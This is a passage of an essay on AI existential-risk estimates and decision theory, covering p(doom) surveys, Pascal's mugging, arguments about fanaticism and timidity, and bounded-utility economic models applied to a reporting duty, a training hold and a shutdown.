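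Language models agree with one another far more than people do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered Grace's question. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. A government should not treat these as 241 independent opinions, because the models probably learned from much of the same writing, including the human estimates.

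Individual researchers have given high figures too. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that a senior researcher at Anthropic also gives a figure of more than 10%.

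Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who has also worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, gives a still higher estimate. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he says he is "not claiming precision". The figure reflects his view that several basic disagreements about AI's future and safety will probably stay open until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants to pause AI development now.

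However, unresolved questions alone do not make the probability 50%. If a catastrophe required three independent things to go wrong, and each had a 50% chance, its probability would be 12.5%. Irving's figure depends on how he thinks the open questions combine. He also believes that human actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. This belief matters more for the break-even test because it implies that some response could remove a large part of the risk.

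The mathematician Timothy Gowers has not settled on a probability of extinction from AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried to be. Until recently, he worried more about climate change. He writes that he is "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position, but he hopes readers will take the problem more seriously.

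Gowers does use an incremental probability in his case for working on the problem. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1%, that would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This figure takes 0.1% to mean a tenth of a percentage point, since a thousandth of the world's eight billion people is eight million. If it meant a thousandth of a 10% risk, the figure would be 800,000. For the United States alone, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth $3.4 trillion, just enough to justify the shutdown. Gowers can make this argument without knowing the baseline risk, but he needs some reason to think the reduction is achievable.

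### Whether risks of several percent are Pascalian

Most of these estimates are far higher than the odds in Pascal's mugging. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests, as a cautious benchmark, that nobody should invoke Pascal's mugging against a risk of one in a million or more. It supports this with examples of precautions that people already accept. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still train for engine failure, and passengers are glad they do. The chance that an asteroid large enough to devastate the planet will strike is between one in a million and one in ten million per century, yet astronomers look for such asteroids and space agencies have tested ways to deflect them.

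A 5% risk is 50,000 times the benchmark. The incremental probabilities in the running example also exceed it. With a prior of 1%, removing a hundredth of the post-warning risk is a reduction almost 300 times the benchmark, and with a prior of 0.1% the reduction is still 30 times the benchmark. A government that adopted the training hold because of these numbers would be making ordinary safety policy, even if the numbers were wrong.

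A commenter on the essay proposed a different test, under which a tiny probability is Pascalian only if it lacks solid evidence and could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. If good astronomical data showed that a tracking programme had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, he would take that figure at face value. The essayist replied that weak evidence is a reason to lower the estimate, perhaps drastically, but that one should then use the lower estimate as usual.

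This exchange explains why the two sides often fail to address each other's arguments. Someone who says that AI risk cannot be Pascalian because its probability is 10% is answering the objection that the probability is too small, but many sceptics are questioning the basis for the 10% estimate.

### Whether the estimates are too unreliable

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most thorough version of that complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster has only a few ways to convince a sceptic, and that all of them fail for existential risk from AI.

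Forecasters can offer only personal judgement about the probability of extinction by AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers", because they have neither data nor theory to work from. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough for comparison. Astronomers can work out the risk from large asteroids because physics connects them to the small ones that have already struck, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and how people govern it.

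Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which, according to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records on questions such as elections and wars) and 89 experts spent months forecasting catastrophic risks. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. Participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

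A good track record does not show whose estimates of small probabilities to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, the two differ on only one forecast in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

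In the running example, that undetectable error would determine whether the measures are worth their cost. Removing a hundredth of a 1% risk is worth $340 billion, more than three times the cost of the training hold, but removing a hundredth of a one-in-a-million risk is worth $34 million, less than the cost of the reporting duty.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument from legitimacy that applies to governments in particular. A private person may change careers on a hunch, but a state that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and in a liberal democracy it should not rely on "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". This is a strong objection to a compulsory two-year shutdown justified by a survey median, but a weaker one to a reporting duty, which restricts very little. Doing nothing also needs justification, since it exposes people to a risk that many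 of them reasonably reject.

An unreliable probability estimate is not necessarily a small one. Officials who think the risk is equally likely to be 3% or 0.03% should use the average, about 1.5%, in an expected-loss calculation, and nearly all of that average comes from the higher figure. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the equal weights are also a guess. But a government that takes no action is also guessing that no available response would reduce the risk by more than its break-even probability.

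Officials can avoid choosing a single estimate by asking how much of the risk each response would have to remove to be worth its cost. The table treats each estimate as the chance that everyone dies, so it overstates the loss for surveys that also counted disempowerment.

| Source of the estimate | Risk | Reporting duty | Training hold | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | 0.38% | 1 in 13,000 | 0.8% | 23% |
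| Median AI expert, 2022 | 3% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | 5% | 1 in 170,000 | 0.06% | 1.8% |
| Irving, 2026 | 50% | 1 in 1.7 million | 0.006% | 0.2% |

The disagreement hardly matters for the reporting duty, which needs to remove only a tiny fraction of the risk on any of these estimates. It matters a great deal for the shutdown, which would have to eliminate almost a quarter of the risk on the superforecasters' estimate but only a five-hundredth on Irving's. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that fit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reporting duty comes close to that description, since information about frontier models has other uses.

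They go further and say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it.

Better evidence could still narrow the disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from a long-running interview podcast. It found that guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mostly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and much less in their values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and describe today's technology in similar terms. They disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. An acceleration warning is evidence about how fast those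 abilities will grow, but it provides little evidence about whether people could recover.

### How much a government can change

Even a perfectly reliable p(doom) would not measure the effect of an intervention, which policy needs, because it does not specify what people do about the danger, as another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor noticed. If everyone expected space agencies to deflect any approaching asteroid, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to close the agencies. Similarly, a forecaster may give a low p(doom) because they expect strict regulation, and a government that relaxed because of that forecast would undermine it. Officials need to estimate the risk both with and without the intervention.

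The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wrote the cost-benefit case for catastrophe prevention with Shulman, builds an argument on this difference in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026). Thornley imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in a dark alley offers to rig the coin for heaven if a passer-by hands over their wallet. The passer-by says that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, and the stranger replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%.

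The reply fails because the passer-by's wallet almost certainly makes no difference to the coin. To show that an action is free of Pascalian reasoning, one must therefore show that it has a reasonable chance of changing the outcome, not only that the baseline risk is high. Thornley thinks people who work on AI safety can often show this, since most of them are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company.

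Thornley's argument has much less force against a government. In the comments on the LessWrong version, he accepts that if the risk is high, the US government or the world as a whole probably has a high chance of averting it, and he considers this too uncontroversial to need saying. A government acts for millions of people at once, so it does not face the puzzle of many individually tiny contributions. It can also compel the companies that train the largest models to act. If the risk is 2.9%, a response that removes more than about 1/29,000 of it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than one in a million.

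But even if a government could avert a catastrophe by some means, that does not show that a given response would avert it. A training hold reduces the risk only if people use the 90 days to find faults or build safeguards. Otherwise the same models arrive three months later. Its effect also depends on what developers elsewhere do during the hold. Conitzer treats the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game in which another party faces the same choice, and a hold that stops only one player may achieve little.

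Few researchers have tried to estimate what responses would achieve. *New paper*, a LessWrong post, describes one attempt, in which 272 AI experts judged 24 kinds of risk from AI. *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken* reports that they gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes if nobody acts over the next five years. With practical safeguards, only five stayed above 10%. This suggests the experts expect safeguards to help a good deal, but a drop from 11% to 9% would change the count as much as a drop from 11% to 1%. The threshold for catastrophe is also a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction.

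A response can also increase the risk, for instance by moving research to less careful developers. If a shutdown has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a twentieth and a 40% chance of raising it by a twentieth, it removes one hundredth of the risk on average, the same fraction as in the worked example. If the chances were even, the incremental probability would be zero, whether the baseline risk was 1% or 50%.

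## Why every way of avoiding fanaticism has a cost

If the possible loss is large enough, cost-benefit analysis favours acting even when the incremental probability is one in a trillion. The natural reply is that some chances are too small to justify a large sacrifice. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) proves that anyone who gives this reply must accept something else that is hard to believe.

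### The devil's offers

In their example, a dying woman has a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and she accepts. He then keeps offering new swaps, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
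|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

After 50,000 swaps she almost certainly dies that night. Each swap looked like a good trade, but together they made her give up a sure year of life for practically nothing.

If she was right to make every swap, the correct theory of risk is reckless, or fanatical, meaning that however small a chance is, a large enough finite payoff makes it better than any given sure payoff. If she should have refused one of the swaps, the correct theory is timid, meaning that at some point no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability. The only other possibility is that each ticket was better than the one before, but the last was no better than the first. Then "better than" is not transitive, so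 A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

A short proof shows that these are the only possibilities. If timidity is false, there is some small cut in probability, say 0.1%, that a large enough increase in the payoff can always outweigh. Take any sure payoff x and any target probability p. After n cuts the probability is 0.999ⁿ, which is below p once n is greater than ln p ÷ ln 0.999. For a target of one in a trillion, that takes about 27,600 cuts. At each cut, choose a payoff large enough to make the new ticket better than the old one. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. Since x and p could have been anything, the theory is reckless.

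The proof does not rely on expected value, so rejecting expected value does not avoid its conclusion. Rejecting transitivity does, but someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C would pay a little for each exchange and end up with what they started with, minus the payments. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to reject transitivity, though they think readers who dislike the alternatives can reasonably find that option more credible than before.

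### The same series with losses

A government usually has to choose between a certain loss now and a small chance of disaster. Ordinary caution often involves the same kind of choice. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) describes Kayla, who has a cough that is probably an allergy. She misses her mother's birthday celebration in case it is Covid and she infects her grandfather. She is very probably disappointing her mother for nothing, but a sacrifice like this can still be right when the stakes are high enough.

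The shutdown in the running example costs $3 trillion, which at $10 million a life is equivalent to 300,000 deaths. Most people would think a 99.9% chance of 3 million deaths is worse than a certain loss of that size. They would think a 99.8% chance of 30 million deaths is worse still, and so on as the probability falls and the death toll rises. If each of these judgments is right, and "worse than" is transitive, the government should pay for the shutdown to remove a one in 10²¹ chance of a large enough catastrophe.

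A government that rejects a step in the series is timid about losses. At some point it would rather risk a larger disaster, however much larger, than accept a slightly higher probability of the smaller one. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible than timidity about gains, because it means taking extreme risks with the worst outcomes. They also doubt that each additional year of suffering matters less than the one before.

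Timidity also causes problems when no outcome is certain to begin with. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. On a timid theory, this may be at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. It seems much better if the prize is changed to save 10,000 lives in 99% of wins and 999 in the other 1%. A second change raises the first number to 100,000 and lowers the other to 998. After a thousand such changes, the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Each change saves one fewer life in an unlikely case and ten times as many in a far likelier one, but a timid person who accepts transitivity must reject at least one of the changes.

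### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Some philosophers conclude that fanaticism is the least bad option. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 to give away. The donor can buy bednets that are certain to prevent one death from malaria, or fund speculative research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

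Wilkinson answers the objection that fanaticism is absurd by arguing that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. Subjects in one study would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. These mistakes are a reason to distrust a first reaction, but a much weaker reason to distrust someone who has done the arithmetic and still rejects the result.

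The first of Wilkinson's more positive arguments is about scale. Suppose officials would sacrifice one life to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a large enough disaster, but would not sacrifice 10,000 lives to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of any disaster, however large. Multiplying the lives on both sides of the first choice by 10,000 gives a choice of the second kind, so the officials' answer changes even though the two choices have the same structure.

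They could be consistent by refusing to give up even something trivial for a one-in-a-billion chance. But they care about disasters that are certain, so there must be a sudden jump somewhere between one in a billion and certainty. No disaster just below the jump, however large, matters as much as the most trivial loss just above it, even though the two probabilities are almost identical. Wilkinson finds both results absurd.

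This argument is about moral value. Wilkinson accepts that scale can matter for money, so a government may still hesitate to pay thirty times as much for thirty times the protection.

### Stochastic dominance and the ancient world

The arguments that Wilkinson considers strongest use a principle called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. According to the principle, the dominant option is better. Few decision theorists dispute this, even among those who reject expected value.

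| Option | Chance of at least 1 unit | Chance of at least 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1 unit with probability 1/2, otherwise nothing | 50% | 0% |
| B: 2 units with probability 1/3, 1 unit with probability 1/3, otherwise nothing | 67% | 33% |
| C: 1 unit for certain | 100% | 0% |

B dominates A, but neither B nor C dominates the other, because C gives a better chance of at least 1 unit and B gives a better chance of 2. The principle therefore leaves the choice between B and C open. It also leaves open the choice between a modest sure gain and a tiny chance of an enormous one, so on its own it does not settle whether fanaticism is true.

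Uncertainty about the rest of the world can change this. Someone who judges options by the total value in all of history might not know how well life went in ancient Egypt. A sure gain of 1 unit lifts the total to a given target only if everything else falls short by 1 unit or less. If the possible values for Egypt are widely spread, the probability of that might be 1 in 10,000. A long shot with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a vast gain can make the difference whenever everything else falls short by any amount. If that happens half the time, the long shot makes the difference with a probability of 1 in 2,000, five times that of the sure gain. With some very widely spread distributions, the long shot is more likely to reach the target whatever the target is, so it stochastically dominates the sure gain.

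Wilkinson calls this a new version of the Egyptology objection. Philosophers first raised the objection against theories such as averageism, which ranks worlds by their average welfare. Under such a theory, the case for having a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. In the new version, someone who rejects fanaticism does not prefer the long shot if they know what happened in Egypt, but must prefer it if they are uncertain enough, even though neither option affects Egypt. They can avoid this only by letting their ranking of the options depend on what actually happened there, which Wilkinson thinks is worse.

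The Indology objection applies the same reasoning to the Indus Valley civilisation, a Bronze Age society about which archaeologists still have much to learn. While the uncertainty lasts, the chooser must prefer the long shot, even though they already know that they would stop preferring it after enough research, whatever the research found. Wilkinson considers this even more absurd than fanaticism.

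### What fanatics have to accept

Fanatics have trouble with dominance too. In the St Petersburg game, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units of value if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value (1/2 × 2, 1/4 × 4, 1/8 × 8), so the total is infinite. Every actual prize is finite, so a player who goes by expected value would be disappointed with any of them.

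Beckstead and Thomas show that the same thing happens on every reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected value. For any payoff x₀, recklessness guarantees some payoff x₁ such that a half chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain, then some x₂ such that a quarter chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers a half chance of x₁, a quarter chance of x₂ and so on is better than every one of its possible results. If two people held separate tickets for this gamble, each would swap any prize they won for the other's unused ticket, even though the two tickets were equally good before anyone played.

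The equivalent for losses is a risk that is worse than any of its possible outcomes. A government facing such a risk would be relieved to learn the actual outcome, however terrible.

Recklessness also makes infinite stakes decisive. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite gain is better than any given sure gain, the same chance of an infinite gain must be better too. Someone who gives in to Pascal's mugger therefore has no good way to refuse Pascal's wager. Beckstead and Thomas imagine distant descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible, and are right. If these people were reckless, they would probably use nearly all their resources to search for it instead of building a utopia. They would probably stop only once they were completely certain of failure, which might never happen.

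A person who cannot decide between theories might hope to compromise, for instance by scoring each outcome with a weighted sum of the utilities that the theories give it:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

If more of the payoff is better according to every theory, and one theory sets no upper limit on the payoff's utility, then the weighted sum of utilities across theories has no upper limit either, however small the weight on that theory. Even slight confidence in a reckless theory therefore makes the mixture reckless. Beckstead and Thomas point out that one can treat this as an objection to combining moral theories in this way.

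### Russell's examination of the arguments

Russell examined Wilkinson's Indology objection and a similar argument by Beckstead and Thomas about distant galaxies, and found that both depend on general principles that fanatics cannot consistently accept.

The argument about galaxies depends on separability, the principle that if X is better than Y, then X plus some distant event is better than Y plus the same event. Russell shows that this principle contradicts stochastic dominance if the number of happy lives is all that matters. Let W be a St Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives. Let X and Y be games with the same odds but one life fewer in every result, so they create 1, 3, 7 and so on. W dominates both, so by separability two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, should be better than X here and Y there.

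Russell then links X and Y with an extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates one fewer than twice the number that W creates. If it lands tails, X and Y change places. Both still have the odds they should have. With the extra coin on heads, the results are:

| First heads in W on flip | Two copies of W | X | Y | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
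| 3 | 16 | 1 | 15 | 16 |

Two copies of W would have to be better than X and Y together, even though the two pairs always create the same number of lives.

The Indology objection depends on a reflection principle, on which one option is no better than another now if it would be no better whatever you learned. Russell proves that nobody can consistently combine this principle with stochastic dominance and fanaticism. A fanatic offered two independent St Petersburg games, one slightly better than the other, prefers the better game. But after learning its result, whatever that is, the fanatic would rather have the other game, still unplayed. Fanatics therefore make the same kind of predictable reversal for which Wilkinson criticizes their opponents.

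Fanatics can repair the galaxy argument for fanaticism by restricting separability to gambles with finitely many possible results. A weaker principle related to the reflection principle, combined with several further assumptions, also implies fanaticism about gains or about losses, but not which. Russell suspects that whatever makes the restricted principles attractive also supports the unrestricted ones, which count against fanaticism, but he does not claim to know which side is right.

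### Two middle positions

Tarsney (2026) argues in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that rational people may take a range of attitudes to extreme risks, but that the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism are both irrational.

A comprehensive anti-fanatic might hold that a sure benefit of $1 billion always outweighs a change in probability of 1 in 1,000, whatever is at stake. Suppose a government follows this rule and faces 1,000 equally likely scenarios. It considers 1,000 policies, one for each scenario. Each policy brings in $1 billion in every scenario but also costs $1,001 billion if its own scenario comes true. The government approves each policy, because the large loss has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Whichever scenario comes true, the government gains $1,000 billion from the policies together and loses $1,001 billion on one of them, so it is certain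 to end up $1 billion worse off.

The new Egyptology objection relies on an effect of background uncertainty that Tarsney also discovered. Wilkinson reports Tarsney's argument that reasonable people are uncertain enough about the total value in the universe for this effect to matter, partly because nobody knows how many planets are inhabited. For such people, stochastic dominance alone would often require following expected value when the chance of success is at least one in a billion, and probably when it is much lower. At more extreme odds, stochastic dominance no longer settles the choice. On Tarsney's earlier view, as Russell describes it, taking such a long shot is neither better nor worse than refusing it.

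All the break-even probabilities in the running example are far above one in a billion, but the argument applies only to someone who is very uncertain about everything else. Wilkinson's example uses a bell-shaped curve with fat tails, and the result is guaranteed if the width of the curve is at least the sure cost divided by the probability of success. For a shutdown that lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000, that threshold is $3 trillion × 1,000, or $3 quadrillion, nearly the value of all Americans now alive. A government that counts only American lives could hardly be that uncertain about things its decision does not affect, though one that counted the whole universe might be.

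Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* defends the common-sense view that tiny probabilities of enormous value should not worry people much. Barrett argues that some arguments for fanaticism work only against implausible versions of moderation, and that the remaining difficulties affect fanatics as well. Barrett begins by noting that some theories work in ordinary contexts but fail at the extremes, as classical mechanics does for very small or very fast objects.

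Russell's results support Barrett's point that fanatics share the difficulties moderates face, since both violate attractive principles. This removes a reason to abandon moderation, but a moderate government still has to decide which chances are too small to justify a given sacrifice.

### Which arguments bind a public body

Some of these requirements apply to any government that has to explain its choices. If officials preferred the training hold to the reporting duty, the shutdown to the hold, and the reporting duty to the shutdown, then whichever they chose, a critic could point to an option they considered better. They would face the same criticism if they chose a response that another stochastically dominated. The case of the 1,000 policies matters too, because governments make thousands of decisions, and small chances that seem negligible one at a time can add up to a certain loss.

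The paradoxes about St Petersburg games and infinite value concern only an ideal agent who has to rank every conceivable gamble, whereas a public body ranks a short list of measures with finite effects. It can confine its analysis to effects within its legal responsibilities, so it does not have to value what happened in ancient Egypt. It also answers to voters and courts, so it has no duty to adopt a weighted sum of all the moral theories its officials have some confidence in.

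People often defend expected value by arguing that maximising it gives the best results over many repeated decisions. Wilkinson thinks this argument has some force in ethics even for long shots, because so many people make decisions that the rare successes eventually occur. The argument works well for road safety, where an agency can offset a bad year against many good ones, but it is much weaker for extinction, which can happen only once and would leave nobody to benefit from the average.

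The devil's series also requires payoffs that can grow without limit. If it starts at 300,000 deaths and multiplies them by ten at each step, the number exceeds the population of the United States at the fourth step and the world's population at the fifth, while the probability is still above 99%. Including Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people would extend the series only to the eleventh step. Smaller increases would let a government reach lower probabilities, but if it follows expected value and counts only Americans, it cannot go below 1 in 1,100, the break-even probability for the shutdown.

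Such a government accepts one of the drawbacks of timidity when it caps the loss it will count. It would spend nothing to turn a catastrophe that kills everyone on Earth into one that kills every American and spares the rest of the world.

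## Limiting how much any loss can count

A government that caps how much the loss from a catastrophe can count is using a form of bounded utility, which limits how good or bad any outcome can be rated. If the worst outcome counts for at most M, lowering its probability by Δp is worth at most Δp × M. The break-even probability for a response that costs C is therefore never below C ÷ M, however many lives its supporters say are at stake.

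A scale of value can have an upper limit, a lower limit or both. An upper limit restricts how much the wealth and cures that AI might bring can count. Restricting AI gives up some of those benefits, so an upper limit makes a government more cautious. A lower limit restricts how much extinction can count, which makes the government less cautious. Only a lower limit stops a tiny probability of catastrophe from justifying a shutdown, but the main economic models of AI risk with bounded utility have only an upper limit.

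### A limit on the benefits

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. He gives a year of life with consumption c the utility

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and ū sets the value of being alive relative to death, which counts as zero. When γ is greater than 1, the second term is negative and rises towards zero as consumption grows, so a year of life is never worth more than ū, however rich people become. When γ equals 1, the formula becomes ū + ln c, which has no upper limit.

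Jones sets ū with the value of a statistical life. A life worth $10 million with 40 years left is worth $250,000 a year, about six times the average American's annual consumption of $40,000. Let today's consumption be 1 and γ be 2, so that utility is ū − 1/c. A year of life is worth six years' consumption if ū is 7. Utility today is therefore 7 − 1 = 6, and unlimited riches would raise it only to 7. If people would otherwise stay at today's standard of living, they should accept an extinction risk δ in return for unlimited riches only if

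(1 − δ) × 7 > 6

which means a risk of less than 1 in 7.

Ordinary growth lowers that figure. If consumption would rise by 2% a year without AI, people would approach the ceiling anyway, and AI would only get them there sooner. With that growth rate, a death rate of 1% a year and a discount rate of 1% after allowing for births, Jones finds that unlimited riches justify a risk of at most 7.1%. His other results also depend on γ and on whether AI improves health:

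| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

In later talks, Jones says the acceptable risk is "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3, but for 10% growth without health gains, the acceptable risk in his own table is that low only when γ is 3.

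If γ is 1 or lower, the prospect of unlimited consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of limitless wealth would justify almost certain extinction, which is fanaticism in favour of AI. An upper limit on how much wealth can count rules this out. A government that worries about Pascalian arguments for a shutdown should want this protection too, because people who promise boundless abundance can multiply a tiny chance of it by its unlimited value to argue against any restriction.

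In a simpler version of the model, the answer depends heavily on estimates that nobody can make precisely. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, people should stop using it once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. With logarithmic utility, reaching that point takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk reaches 33%. With γ = 2, it takes four and a half years, and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the threshold falls to five years' consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so people should never start using AI, even with logarithmic utility.

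Better health raises the acceptable risk from AI much more than wealth does, because it adds years of life instead of making each year more comfortable. On Jones's assumptions with γ = 2, halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 26% even if AI brought no extra growth. The people in the model don't care whether they die of cancer or because of AI, so they will accept more of one risk to reduce the other.

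The model also implies that poorer people should accept larger risks. With γ = 2 and no ordinary growth, someone with half the average American's consumption would accept a risk of up to 2 in 7 for unlimited riches, twice the average person's limit. But the formula also implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the average, about $5,700 a year. That is a reason not to trust a curve fitted to average Americans for people with very different lives.

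### Why another model finds a far lower tolerable risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an AI that takes over all the important decisions. Either its goals conflict with human survival and everyone dies at once, or it serves people perfectly and the economy grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. With their preferred risk aversion of 1.5 (their θ, which plays the same role as γ) and discount rate of 3%, the highest acceptable probability of extinction is 0.28%. One sentence of the paper gives 0.0028%, but this appears to be a slip, because the table has 0.0028 as a proportion and the later discussion gives 0.28%. The limit falls to about 0.001% if risk aversion is 2, and rises to 45% with logarithmic utility.

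Most of the difference from Jones comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum that people need to survive. Their results fit a present consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum, which makes a year of life worth roughly 430 years' consumption, compared with Jones's six. With Jones's value, the acceptable risk in their model would be about 16%. A government should therefore check whether it accepts the valuation behind the 0.28% figure before quoting it.

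They also calculate that if extinction were certain to follow the takeover, people should accept the takeover only if extinction came at least 196 years later. At a discount rate of 3%, everything that happens after 196 years has 0.28% of the weight of the whole future, so losing it is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything immediately.

### Why an upper limit does not cap the loss

In both models, extinction destroys every future year and the ceiling applies only to each year separately, so the total loss grows as the discount rate falls. For γ = 2, lowering Jones's combined rate of discounting and mortality from 2% to 0.1% would reduce the risk worth taking for unlimited riches from 7.1% to 0.7%. At a rate of zero, no risk would be acceptable, because extinction would destroy an endless future, while AI would only help people reach the ceiling sooner than they otherwise would.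 Growiec and Prettner's limit on acceptable risk falls from 0.28% to 0.08% at a discount rate of 0.2%.

Health benefits can reverse this result. In one of Jones's cases with less discounting, the acceptable risk for γ = 2 rises from 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged to 91% if AI halves it, because every later generation would also live longer. A government that gives great weight to the future could use this model to defend either extreme caution or extreme risk-taking.

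When γ is greater than 1, the same formula lets utility fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman's dismal theorem depends on this property. With γ = 2, a person who survived on a hundredth of today's consumption would have a utility of 7 − 100 = −93, far worse than death. When γ is less than 1, utility has a lower limit but no upper one, and no value of γ provides both.

Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, propose several utility functions that are bounded both above and below. They do so because gambles with infinite expected utility contradict the axioms of expected utility theory. Anyone who keeps the axioms must either limit utility or exclude such gambles, including many of the fat-tailed distributions popular in models of climate change.

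### Capping the loss in the running example

Suppose the government decides that no catastrophe will count for more than ten times the value of all the Americans now alive. The largest loss it can enter in a calculation is then $34 quadrillion, equivalent to 3.4 billion lives at $10 million each. The shutdown costs $3 trillion, so it breaks even at

$3 trillion ÷ $34 quadrillion = 8.8 × 10⁻⁵

or about 1 in 11,000. That figure stays the same whether someone claims that 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake or 10³⁰.

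| Largest loss that can count | Reporting duty | Training hold | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present American lives | 1 in 3.4 million | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Ten times as much | 1 in 34 million | 1 in 340,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| A hundred times as much | 1 in 340 million | 1 in 3.4 million | 1 in 110,000 |
| No cap, 10¹⁶ future lives | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 33 billion |

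Capping the loss from extinction at ten times the loss of everyone now alive cuts the value of removing a one-in-ten-billion chance of extinction from $10 trillion to $3.4 million, which is less than even the reporting duty would cost. Under the cap, someone who wants a shutdown must argue that it would reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 11,000.

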